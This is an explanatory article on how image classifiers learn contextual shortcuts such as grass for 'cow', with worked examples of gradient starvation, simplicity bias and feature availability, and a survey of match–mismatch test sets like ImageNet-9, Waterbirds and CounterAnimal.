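# Contextual shortcuts in image classifiers and training networks toward brain activity to reduce them

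## What is a shortcut, and when does context become one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "kitchen". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from large collections of labelled pictures. In those pictures, cows mostly stand on grass, and kitchens often have food in them. A network can therefore use the grass or the food to find the right label, and then fail on a picture that lacks them. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. One proposed remedy is to train the network so that its internal activity resembles activity in the brains of people or animals viewing the same pictures.

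Beery, Van Horn and Perona give the best-known illustration in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photograph, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

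Because a few photographs are weak evidence, the same researchers also measured the effect using camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new sites. It mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the region and its species were the same. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, which suggests that the background caused some of the errors. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, and lighting still differs between sites, so these figures don't measure exactly how much the background contributes.

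### How a network arrives at a label

A neural network receives a picture as a grid of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does a fairly simple calculation on the previous layer's output. The values a layer computes are called features. Features in early layers tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts in small patches, while those in later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The final layer turns the last set of features into a score for each possible label.

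Training a network means setting its weights, the adjustable numbers that control what each layer computes. The weights start out random. The network processes a labelled picture, a formula called the loss function measures how far its output is from the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance. These steps repeat, usually over a very large number of pictures. Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned useful features this way and adjusts its weights further, using a smaller set of pictures or adding an extra goal to the loss.

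An image classifier is trained with a loss function that compares its outputs with labels, and nothing in that training defines what a cow is. The network can therefore use any feature that brings its outputs closer to the labels, and grass may work as well as horns. Why networks so often rely on grass is a question about learning dynamics.

### Shortcuts and intended features

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who illustrate it with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned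 to use position and ignore shape.

A network could have solved the original task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People mean the labels to refer to shape, so shape is the *intended feature*, the property that makes the label true. For "cow", the intended feature is the animal itself. People choose the intended feature, and nothing in the training pictures reveals which one they chose.

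A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it uses a feature other than the intended one. Researchers usually test a network by splitting one collection of pictures at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. The test pictures are then *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same source under the same conditions as the training pictures, so they share any accidental pairings. *Out-of-distribution* pictures come from different conditions; for example, they may show objects outside their usual settings. The table sorts four rules for the star-and-moon task by where they work.

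| Rule | Training pictures | New in-distribution pictures | Pictures with positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall of individual training pictures | works | fails | fails |
| Position (a shortcut) | works | works | fails |
| Shape (the intended feature) | works | works | works |

The shortcut and the intended rule give different results only in the last column, so a high score on an ordinary test set cannot show which of the two a network has learned. An out-of-distribution test helps only if it changes the feature that the shortcut relies on. For example, moving the stars and moons to new positions would not expose a network that counts pixels, and someone who ran only that test could conclude that the network had learned the intended rule. Detecting pixel counting requires stars and moons of varied size.

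Whether a regularity in the data becomes a shortcut also depends on what the network can readily pick up. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, which can give each position in the image its own weight. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have relied on the position shortcut.

Other authors use "spurious correlations" to mean much the same thing. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which cites the 2020 paper, uses the phrase for signals that correlate with the label in training and cause failures when that correlation changes at test time.

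### Context depends on the label

A *contextual cue* is something that usually accompanies the labelled thing without being part of what the label means. Grass, for example, is a contextual cue for "cow". A network that relies on such a cue can miss the object when the cue is absent, or report the object when only the cue is present. Geirhos and colleagues cite a report of the second error, in which a network captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

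We can only ask whether a network relies on context once the label is fixed, because the label determines which features count as context. Grass is context for the label "cow", but it is part of what "pasture" means, and a cow standing on it is then the context. In object recognition the contextual cue is usually the background, while in scene recognition, where the task is to name the kind of place, it is usually the objects. *Play the (Mis)Match* (Lin, Lee and Kuo, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen, where the intended feature is the spatial layout of the room and the cue is the food.

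Objects that appear alongside the subject can also be contextual cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading associations from the errors of GPT-4o, a model that answers questions about pictures. An umbrella can lead a model to report rain under a visibly sunny sky, and ski poles can lead it to label a walker as a skier. Yang and colleagues classify companion objects and backgrounds separately, but both fit the definition of a contextual cue given above.

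A texture shortcut, by contrast, relies on the surface of the object itself, as when a network labels a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant". Researchers disagree about how much networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. That dispute is about the object and doesn't settle what role its surroundings play.

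### When using context makes sense

It would be a mistake to treat every use of context as an error. Invented numbers make this plain. Suppose a collection has 400 photographs, 100 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms, and that food appears in 80% of the kitchens and 5% of the other rooms. Food is then present in 80 kitchens and 15 other rooms. Of the 95 photographs with food, 80 show kitchens, about 84%. Written as probabilities:

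$$P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{food}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.80}{0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.05} \approx 0.84$$

The chance that a photograph shows a kitchen is 25%, but it rises to 84% if the photograph contains food, so ignoring the food would waste good evidence. Even the crude rule "kitchen if there is food, otherwise some other room" classifies 365 of the 400 photographs correctly, or 91%.

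However, the rule's errors are not random, because the 20 kitchens it misses are the ones without food. Now suppose food appears in 20% of rooms of every kind. Of the 80 photographs with food, 20 show kitchens, so the chance of a kitchen given food is 25%, the same as for any photograph, and food no longer helps identify kitchens. The crude rule gets 65% right, which is worse than answering "not a kitchen" every time (75%).

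A better rule weighs the food against the rest of the picture. In the original collection, food is 16 times as common in kitchens as in other rooms, which moves the odds of a kitchen from 1:3 to 16:3. Suppose the photograph also shows a layout with a bed and a wardrobe, which is 100 times as common in the other rooms as in kitchens. If food and layout vary independently within each kind of room, the odds fall to 16:300, or about a 5% chance of a kitchen. Context becomes a shortcut when the cue determines the label even though the intended feature is available, or when the rule relies on the cue as much as before after the cue and the label stop occurring together.

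*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of recent vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It divides the evidence about an object into the region that contains the object and the scene around it. When the region gives only weak evidence, expectations from the scene tend to dominate. In one example, GPT-5 overlooks a train in an office, and in another it reports a ball on a baseball field that has none.

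Li and colleagues' small controlled test began with 50 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers matched what the scene suggested. They then changed the object in each question but kept the picture and the correct answer. For the 25 questions with the answer "yes", they chose an object that was present but fitted the scene less well, for example replacing "Is there a baseball bat?" with "Is there a vehicle?" For the 25 with the answer "no", they chose an absent object that fitted the scene better, for example asking about a sheep instead of a truck for a rural picture with a cow in it. GPT-5's F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, fell from 100 to about 61. The change of object may have contributed to this drop as well as the broken context, since a cow is easier to mistake for a sheep than for a truck in any setting. Li and colleagues therefore seem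 to go too far in attributing the drop to broken context alone on the grounds that the pictures had not changed. GPT-5 scored about 79 on their full benchmark of 2,000 questions.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images*, tested eight models on computer-generated pictures. The best, GPT-4.1, scored 86% on ordinary scenes and 62% on scenes that put objects in unlikely places. People scored 96% on the whole collection of odd pictures, which also included things like impossible sizes. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores may not hold for newer ones. Still, training on far larger and more varied collections had not removed the problem by then.

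### Brain recordings as a second source of guidance

The human score of 96% is one reason to look to the brain for help. Most of the recordings from people come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When a brain region becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it, and the scanner tracks the resulting change in blood oxygen over the next few seconds. fMRI gives one combined signal for each *voxel*, a small cube of tissue that holds a great many nerve cells.

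The kitchen study by Lin and colleagues uses the Natural Scenes Dataset. *Brain3D* (2024), a paper on generating three-dimensional objects from brain scans, reports that the dataset's voxels measure 1.8 millimetres on a side and that the scanner took a reading every 1.6 seconds. Eight adults viewed thousands of photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. For each photograph, the recordings give a long list of numbers, one per voxel. A layer of a neural network also produces a list of numbers for each photograph, called features. Researchers can therefore compare the two lists and fine-tune a network so that its features predict or resemble the brain responses.

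It matters a good deal which part of the brain the training data comes from. The *ventral visual stream* is a chain of areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through areas including V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Cells in V1 respond to simple things such as an edge at a certain angle, while responses in the inferior temporal cortex depend much more on what the object is. The early areas loosely resemble a network's early layers, and the later areas its later layers. *Scene-selective cortex* consists of three areas that respond more to places than to objects: the parahippocampal place area (PPA), the retrosplenial complex (RSC) and the occipital place area (OPA). These areas are an obvious source of data for training a network to recognise a kitchen by its layout. For recognising the cow on the beach, the object areas might be a better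 choice.

Much of the work on brain-guided training has tested whether networks withstand noise and other small disturbances to the picture. Coping with a change of surroundings is a different ability, just as coping with changed positions differed from coping with changed sizes in the star-and-moon task.

People use context too. Smith and Federmeier found that the brain's electrical activity carries traces of learned links between scenes and objects. But Geirhos and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological studies, report that losing the usual context harms people's judgements much less than networks'. The human brain keeps enough information about the cow to recognise it on the sand. Do recordings of brain activity capture that information, and can a network learn from them to rely less on the grass?

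## Why do networks learn contextual cues in place of the intended ones?

Cows spend much of their time on grass, so photographs of them often show grass. Dataset builders tend to choose clear, typical photographs, which strengthens the pairing and can make exceptions very rare. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of its 162,000 training pictures (0.85%) show blond men, so a network can learn to recognise blond hair partly by recognising women.

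Co-occurrence explains only part of why networks learn contextual cues. Every picture correctly labelled "cow" contains a cow, but only most of them contain grass, so the cow is the better predictor, and a network that picked the best predictor would learn it. How training works also matters, because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, and training picks up some features much faster than others.

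### Two features in competition

A very small model is enough to show the effect. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and that each picture comes down to two numbers. The intended feature $x_1$, the animal, always agrees with the label but is small: 0.3 for cows and −0.3 for camels. The contextual cue $x_2$, grass or sand, has size 1 but agrees with the label in only 90% of the pictures. The model computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Training adjusts the two weights to reduce the logistic loss, averaged over all pictures:

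$$L = \text{average of } \ln\left(1 + e^{-y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}\right)$$

The gradient tells the optimiser how far to move each weight. It depends on the error $e$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Write $e_{\text{match}}$ for the error on pictures where the cue agrees with the label and $e_{\text{mis}}$ for the error on the others. The sizes of the two gradients are then

$$g_1 = 0.3\,(0.9\,e_{\text{match}} + 0.1\,e_{\text{mis}}), \qquad g_2 = 0.9\,e_{\text{match}} - 0.1\,e_{\text{mis}}$$

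With both weights at zero, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so both errors are 0.5. That makes $g_1 = 0.15$ and $g_2 = 0.40$, so the cue's weight initially grows about 2.7 times as fast as the other weight. The cue's contribution to the score grows almost nine times as fast, because the other weight multiplies a feature of only 0.3.

Nothing in these formulas marks $x_1$ as the animal. The cue leads because it is larger, even though it is less reliable. If both features had size 1, the intended one would start with a gradient of 0.5 and lead from the first step. At size 0.3, the intended feature starts behind whenever the cue agrees with the label in more than 65% of the pictures.

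The next table shows the model during training with a learning rate of 1, so each step changes each weight by the full size of its gradient. The scores are for a cow, so a positive score is correct.

| Step | Intended weight | Cue weight | Gradient on intended weight | Score, cow on grass | Score, cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
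| 50 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 110 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 2.9 | about 0 |

For about the first 110 steps, the model labels every cow on sand as a camel. If the data had not contained the cue, the model would have classified every picture correctly after one step.

### How a confident cue starves the intended feature

After ten steps, the error on matching pictures has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.13. Those pictures make up 90% of the data, so little error is left for learning about the animal. The gradient on the intended weight has fallen from 0.15 to 0.06, whereas in a model without the cue it would still be about 0.12.

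Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they described how common features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength when training includes a penalty on large weights. The proof treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, which is accurate for very wide networks but less so for those in everyday use.

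They also showed the effect in an ordinary two-layer network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, which requires a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Neither longer training, a different optimiser nor several standard forms of regularisation restored the curved boundary.

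If lost error is the cause, then keeping the network from becoming too confident should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on large output scores, a method they call spectral decoupling. In one test, networks had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label for 80% or 90% of the training digits but only 10% of the test digits. Accuracy on the test digits was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour, but the network with the penalty had also learned enough about shape to outweigh it.

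This supports the proposed mechanism, with some reservations. A quarter of the digits had deliberately wrong labels, so shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy, and colour was the better predictor during training. The researchers also used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty. The CelebA images are closer to ordinary photographs. On these, accuracy for the rarest group, blond men, rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

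Gradient starvation can be useful when test pictures have the same dominant feature as the training pictures, because failing to learn weaker features protects the network from fitting noise. It also suggests one reason why brain recordings might help reduce shortcuts. A loss that compares the network's features with brain responses has its own error, which remains after the network gets the label right. Whether reducing that error teaches the network to rely on the cow rather than the grass depends on what the recordings contain.

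### When the intended feature is good enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why networks use a cue even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and is easy to read. Earlier explanations mostly assumed that the intended feature was noisy or complicated. The paper's simplest dataset has the same form as the worked example. On this dataset, the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest points, ignores the cue entirely. Gradient descent approaches that classifier given unlimited time, so it is puzzling that training still produces classifiers that use the cue.

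Training gets there slowly, however. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's contribution to the score, relative to the intended feature's, shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and that this ratio starts higher when the cue agrees with the label more often. Halving the ratio therefore means roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In the worked example, the cue's weight settles near 1.1 while the intended feature's weight keeps growing, ever more slowly. The researchers call this failure a *statistical skew*. The cue gets into the weights early, when errors are large, and later gradients are too small to remove it quickly.

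To isolate the effect in neural networks, they built a training set in which an added cue agreed with the label exactly half the time. They then duplicated the pictures in which the cue and label agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the cue, although the duplication added no new pictures. This held for a simple network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, on small photographs with a coloured line added.

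Real images have a second problem, which unlimited training would not solve. A large collection contains some odd examples, and classifying all of them by shape with a safe margin takes large weights. The pictures that break the pairing are fewer and include fewer odd examples, so smaller weights are enough for them. The maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that do the job. It can keep them small by letting the cue handle most of the pictures and using a modest shape rule for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. For a cue of size 1 in a linear model, they show that the cue's weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

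$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the exceptions are as hard to classify by shape as the full set, $r = 1$ and the upper limit is zero, so the cue gets no weight. If $r = 0.04$, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers a picture's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any picture that had only the guaranteed margin of 1.

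The two skews account for all the failures in the researchers' simple linear tasks. The researchers expect other mechanisms to also contribute in deep networks and real tasks, so a single remedy may not be enough.

### Simple features can win even when they predict less well

In the worked example, the size of a feature determined how fast the model learned it, but complexity matters too. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. One threshold separates the classes for a simple feature, while for a more complex one the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so separating them takes several thresholds.

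In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features across the test examples did not change performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Networks learned the complex features perfectly well when the simple one was missing, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

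*Simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules first, is usually considered a strength because simple rules often carry over better to new data. Here it lowered accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data. When the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time and each complex feature predicted it 100% of the time, networks still used only the simple one. Their test accuracy stopped at about 95%, and tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not improve it.

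Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. Each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half, with 0 paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the features and made them differ greatly in complexity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Ordinary photographs rarely divide so neatly into halves. Networks trained on them probably seldom neglect the intended feature completely, since experiments that retrain only a network's last layer suggest that the earlier layers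 often still represent it.

It's also unclear what counts as simple in a photograph. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues examined spatial frequencies, which range from broad shading (low) to fine detail (high). Earlier studies had found that networks predicting continuous quantities learn low frequencies first. Wang and colleagues found that classification networks first learned whichever frequencies best distinguished a class, including the highest ones. When a network was trained on ten classes of photographs, zebras and hummingbirds were among the first it learned, and both have unusual frequency patterns. Which features are easy to learn thus depends partly on the other classes in the dataset.

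### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that much earlier work had mixed together. They are *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. In the worked example, the animal is more predictive than the background (100% against 90%) but less available (0.3 against 1).

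Their main experiments used artificial data in which they could set the two properties independently. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and counted as *shortcut bias* only the network's reliance on the cue beyond that classifier's. This comparison matters because some use of a correlated cue can be sensible, as with food in kitchens. Networks preferred the less predictive feature when its advantage in availability was large enough. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias.

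Linear models, however, showed little bias. This limits the worked example, which is also linear. Its early preference for the cue is mostly temporary, and long training would correct it. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias after training. Hermann and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, which relies on several approximations. They find that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is availability and $\mu$ increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 99% of the time has $\mu \approx 2.33$, and one that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the weaker predictor if it is more than about 1.8 times as available.

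A feature's availability in a picture depends partly on the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even though it was the less reliable indicator. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal in front of it, which may partly explain why networks learn cues such as grass.

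They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted, by much more than it would for the optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. Since these changes didn't alter how often the background matched the label, the improvements are good evidence that availability has an effect of its own.

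This account explains the kitchen example less well than the cow example. Food usually covers less of a photograph than the room does, and it comes in many shapes and colours. It might still be easier to extract, because an apple looks much the same in any room, while a room's layout looks different from each camera angle. None of these experiments compares food with room layout, so any explanation of why a network would prefer the food is a guess.

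### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network uses small filters, so it combines information from distant parts of an image only in its later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention, which lets each patch draw on all the others from the first layer, so one might expect it to learn contextual cues more readily.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects. They added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to each training image, and its position indicated the class. All the networks did almost perfectly on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. Without the square, accuracy fell most for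 transformers and least for convolutional networks. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the square.

A later version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), also reports that convolutional networks were most resistant to the shortcut at low learning rates. Transformers without positional encodings, the signals that mark each patch's position in the image, made almost no use of the real features. If the cue was again a square's position, this result is surprising, because removing the encodings should have made position harder to detect.

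The ranking may not hold for natural scenes. Convolutional networks have an advantage when the cue is position, as Geirhos and colleagues noted of the stars and moons. They don't have this advantage when the cue is grass, because small filters easily detect its colour and texture. Transformers also tend to need more training data than convolutional networks, so small datasets may have put them at a disadvantage. Suhail and Sethi leave natural cues and larger models to future work. Their experiments show that a network's design affects which shortcuts it learns, but not that transformers rely more on context in general.

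### Do more data and larger networks solve the problem?

More pictures do little to change the network's preference for the cue unless they break the pairing between cue and label more often. The gradients in the worked example are averages, so ten times as many pictures with the same 90% agreement would give the same gradients. If the cue agreed with the label only 60% of the time, its starting gradient would be 0.10, and the network would favor the intended feature from the start.

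Balanced data may not prevent every harm from simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even without an obvious shortcut, a network can still perform worse on one group of pictures because that group is more complex for the network.

Exceptions also explain why longer training eventually corrects the misclassified cows on sand in the worked example, whereas Suhail and Sethi found that it made networks more dependent on the white square. Their square always agreed with the label, so the training set contained no exceptions that could correct the rule. If grass and sand had always agreed with the label in the worked example, the cue's contribution to the score would have stayed 11 times as large as the animal's, however long training lasted.

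Larger networks don't reliably help either. Depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, and Wang and colleagues found that neither greater capacity nor common ways of varying the training images fully prevented frequency shortcuts. Shah and colleagues could not restore the complex features by combining several independently trained networks or by adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. These models are all small by current standards, but the recent vision-language models described earlier also lost accuracy when objects appeared in unlikely scenes. In June 2026, Park, Lee and colleagues were still investigating why classifiers do well on matching data by using cues that fail under conflict (*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*).

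Broad pretraining is more promising. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, froze its features and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. The network relied less on the background, though the background's size and clarity still affected its answers. The researchers suggest that during pretraining the network had learned to disregard some of the variation in pictures. Pretrained features can therefore make the bird easier to detect, even if the new pictures still pair it with water.

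## How do match and mismatch test sets expose reliance on context?

To tell a contextual shortcut from the intended rule, researchers keep the label fixed and change the cue. The *match set* holds pictures in which the contextual cue agrees with the label as usual, such as cows on grass. In the *mismatch set*, the cue is absent or points to another label, as with cows on sand. The *match–mismatch gap* is the difference between the two accuracies:

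$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on the match set} - \text{accuracy on the mismatch set}$$

A network that correctly labels 90% of the cows on grass and 70% of the cows on sand has an accuracy gap of 20 percentage points. If the two sets differ only in background, the background explains the gap, apart from chance. The main difficulty is meeting that condition, because it is hard to change an animal's surroundings without changing anything else.

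A network can also use a background cue without showing an accuracy gap between the match and mismatch sets. Suppose it answers "cow" whenever its score is positive, and that in one picture the animal adds 0.5 to the score and the grass adds 0.4. If sand replaces the grass and subtracts 0.4, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The answer is still "cow", although the grass supplied almost half of the original score. Only changes that push a score across zero affect the gap, so its size depends on how clearly the test pictures show the animals as well as on the network.

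### Removing, neutralising or contradicting the cue

A researcher can remove the cue, for example by using photographs of kitchens without food, or replace it with something neutral, such as a plain black background behind the cow. The harshest test replaces the cue with one that points to another label, such as sand if sand usually appears with camels. In the example above, the score would be 0.5 with a neutral background but only 0.1 with sand, because sand removes support for "cow" and adds support for "camel".

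Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made it possible to compare such designs on the same objects. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, vehicles and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. A program then cut out each object and pasted it onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on ordinary pictures of the nine classes.

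| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from another picture of its own class ("mixed-same") | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class ("mixed-rand") | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list ("mixed-next") | 71.2% |

Accuracy is 5.8 points lower than on mixed-same with black backgrounds, 14.3 points lower with random ones and 18.7 points lower with backgrounds that always contradict the label. Random backgrounds are neutral only on average. With nine classes, about eight in nine of them come from the wrong class, which explains why their gap is close to the one for contradictory backgrounds.

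Xiao and colleagues used the difference in accuracy between mixed-same and mixed-rand as their standard measure. This difference was 6 to 14 points for networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and about 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. They found that neither finer labels nor more training pictures explained much of the gap between the two groups of networks.

The mixed-same pictures control for *editing artefacts*, the rough edges and traces of the old background that cutting and pasting leaves behind. Between the original photographs and mixed-rand, accuracy fell by 20.7 points for the network in the table and by 19.9 points for a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet. But the pretrained network had already lost 13.9 points on mixed-same, where the background still came from the right class. From mixed-same to mixed-rand it lost only 6.0 more, compared with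 14.3 for the other network. Comparing only the original photographs with mixed-rand would hide this difference in how much the two networks depended on backgrounds.

Artefacts in the test images can leak information about the label. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black backgrounds, it still scored about 23% on pictures with the object covered up, compared with 11% for guessing. They suggest that the network may have detected the size of the covered area, which is a clue to the object's class.

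An average over random backgrounds also hides the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each mixed-same picture with the mixed-rand picture that shows the same object at the same size and position. Pairing shows which answers change with the background. If ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the accuracy gap between the two sets is zero, even though the background changed twenty answers.

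### Why the label must stay fixed

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, the set of pasted birds described earlier. Its two labels and two backgrounds divide the pictures into four groups. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures and that labels a picture by finding the text that fits it best. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, a gap of 18.2 points. For landbirds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water, a gap of 8.6 points.

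CLIP classified landbirds on water, a mismatch, more accurately than waterbirds on water, a match. A test with mostly waterbirds in its match set and mostly landbirds in its mismatch set could therefore find no gap between the two. Researchers can avoid this by giving both sets the same mix of labels. Many also report the accuracy of the worst group, here the 70.1% for waterbirds on land, as *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) does. This is useful because a network can shrink its gap by getting worse on the easy groups, which would not improve its worst-group accuracy.

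### Natural photographs

Unedited photographs avoid pasting artefacts but give the researcher less control over other differences between the test sets. Beery and colleagues reduced some of these differences in their camera-trap study. They trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested the familiar sites on pictures from odd-numbered days, because splitting the pictures at a single date would have mixed in seasonal changes in plants and animals. They also checked that the familiar and new sites had a similar overall mix of species.

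In the error rates given earlier, error was 22 percentage points higher at new sites than at familiar ones with full pictures, and about 11 points higher with cropped ones. By this measure, cropping halved the network's dependence on the site. In relative terms, however, error at new sites was 115% higher with full pictures and 140% higher with cropped ones, because cropping reduced error proportionally more at familiar sites. The gap in points and the ratio of errors can thus move in opposite directions, and interpreting either requires the underlying accuracies.

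A mismatch set may also be harder for reasons unrelated to context. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that crowd workers photographed against varied backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints and in unusual orientations. Networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the objects and gave networks only what was inside. This recovered about 10 to 15 points of the drop, compared with the published scores. In one case, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

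Even that recovery isn't all due to context, since cropping again enlarges the object and also removes other objects that the network might name instead. Borji also found that people had trouble with many of the pictures, and that these tended to be hard for networks too.

### How the choice of pictures shapes the gap

The CounterAnimal test set also uses natural photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured how accurately one version of CLIP classified each species against different backgrounds. If the accuracy varied by more than 5%, they put the pictures with the highest-scoring background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-scoring background in a "hard"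 group. The set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. On polar bears, for example, this CLIP model scored 98% against snow and 71% against grass.

The model that chose the pictures scored 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard group, a gap of 30.2 points. Three models with the same architecture but other training data had gaps of 22 to 24 points. The first model's gap is probably larger partly because its own results were used to choose the pictures. Some of a model's best and worst results are due to luck, so selecting them makes the measured gap too large. Larger CLIP models with carefully filtered training data had gaps as low as 9.4 points.

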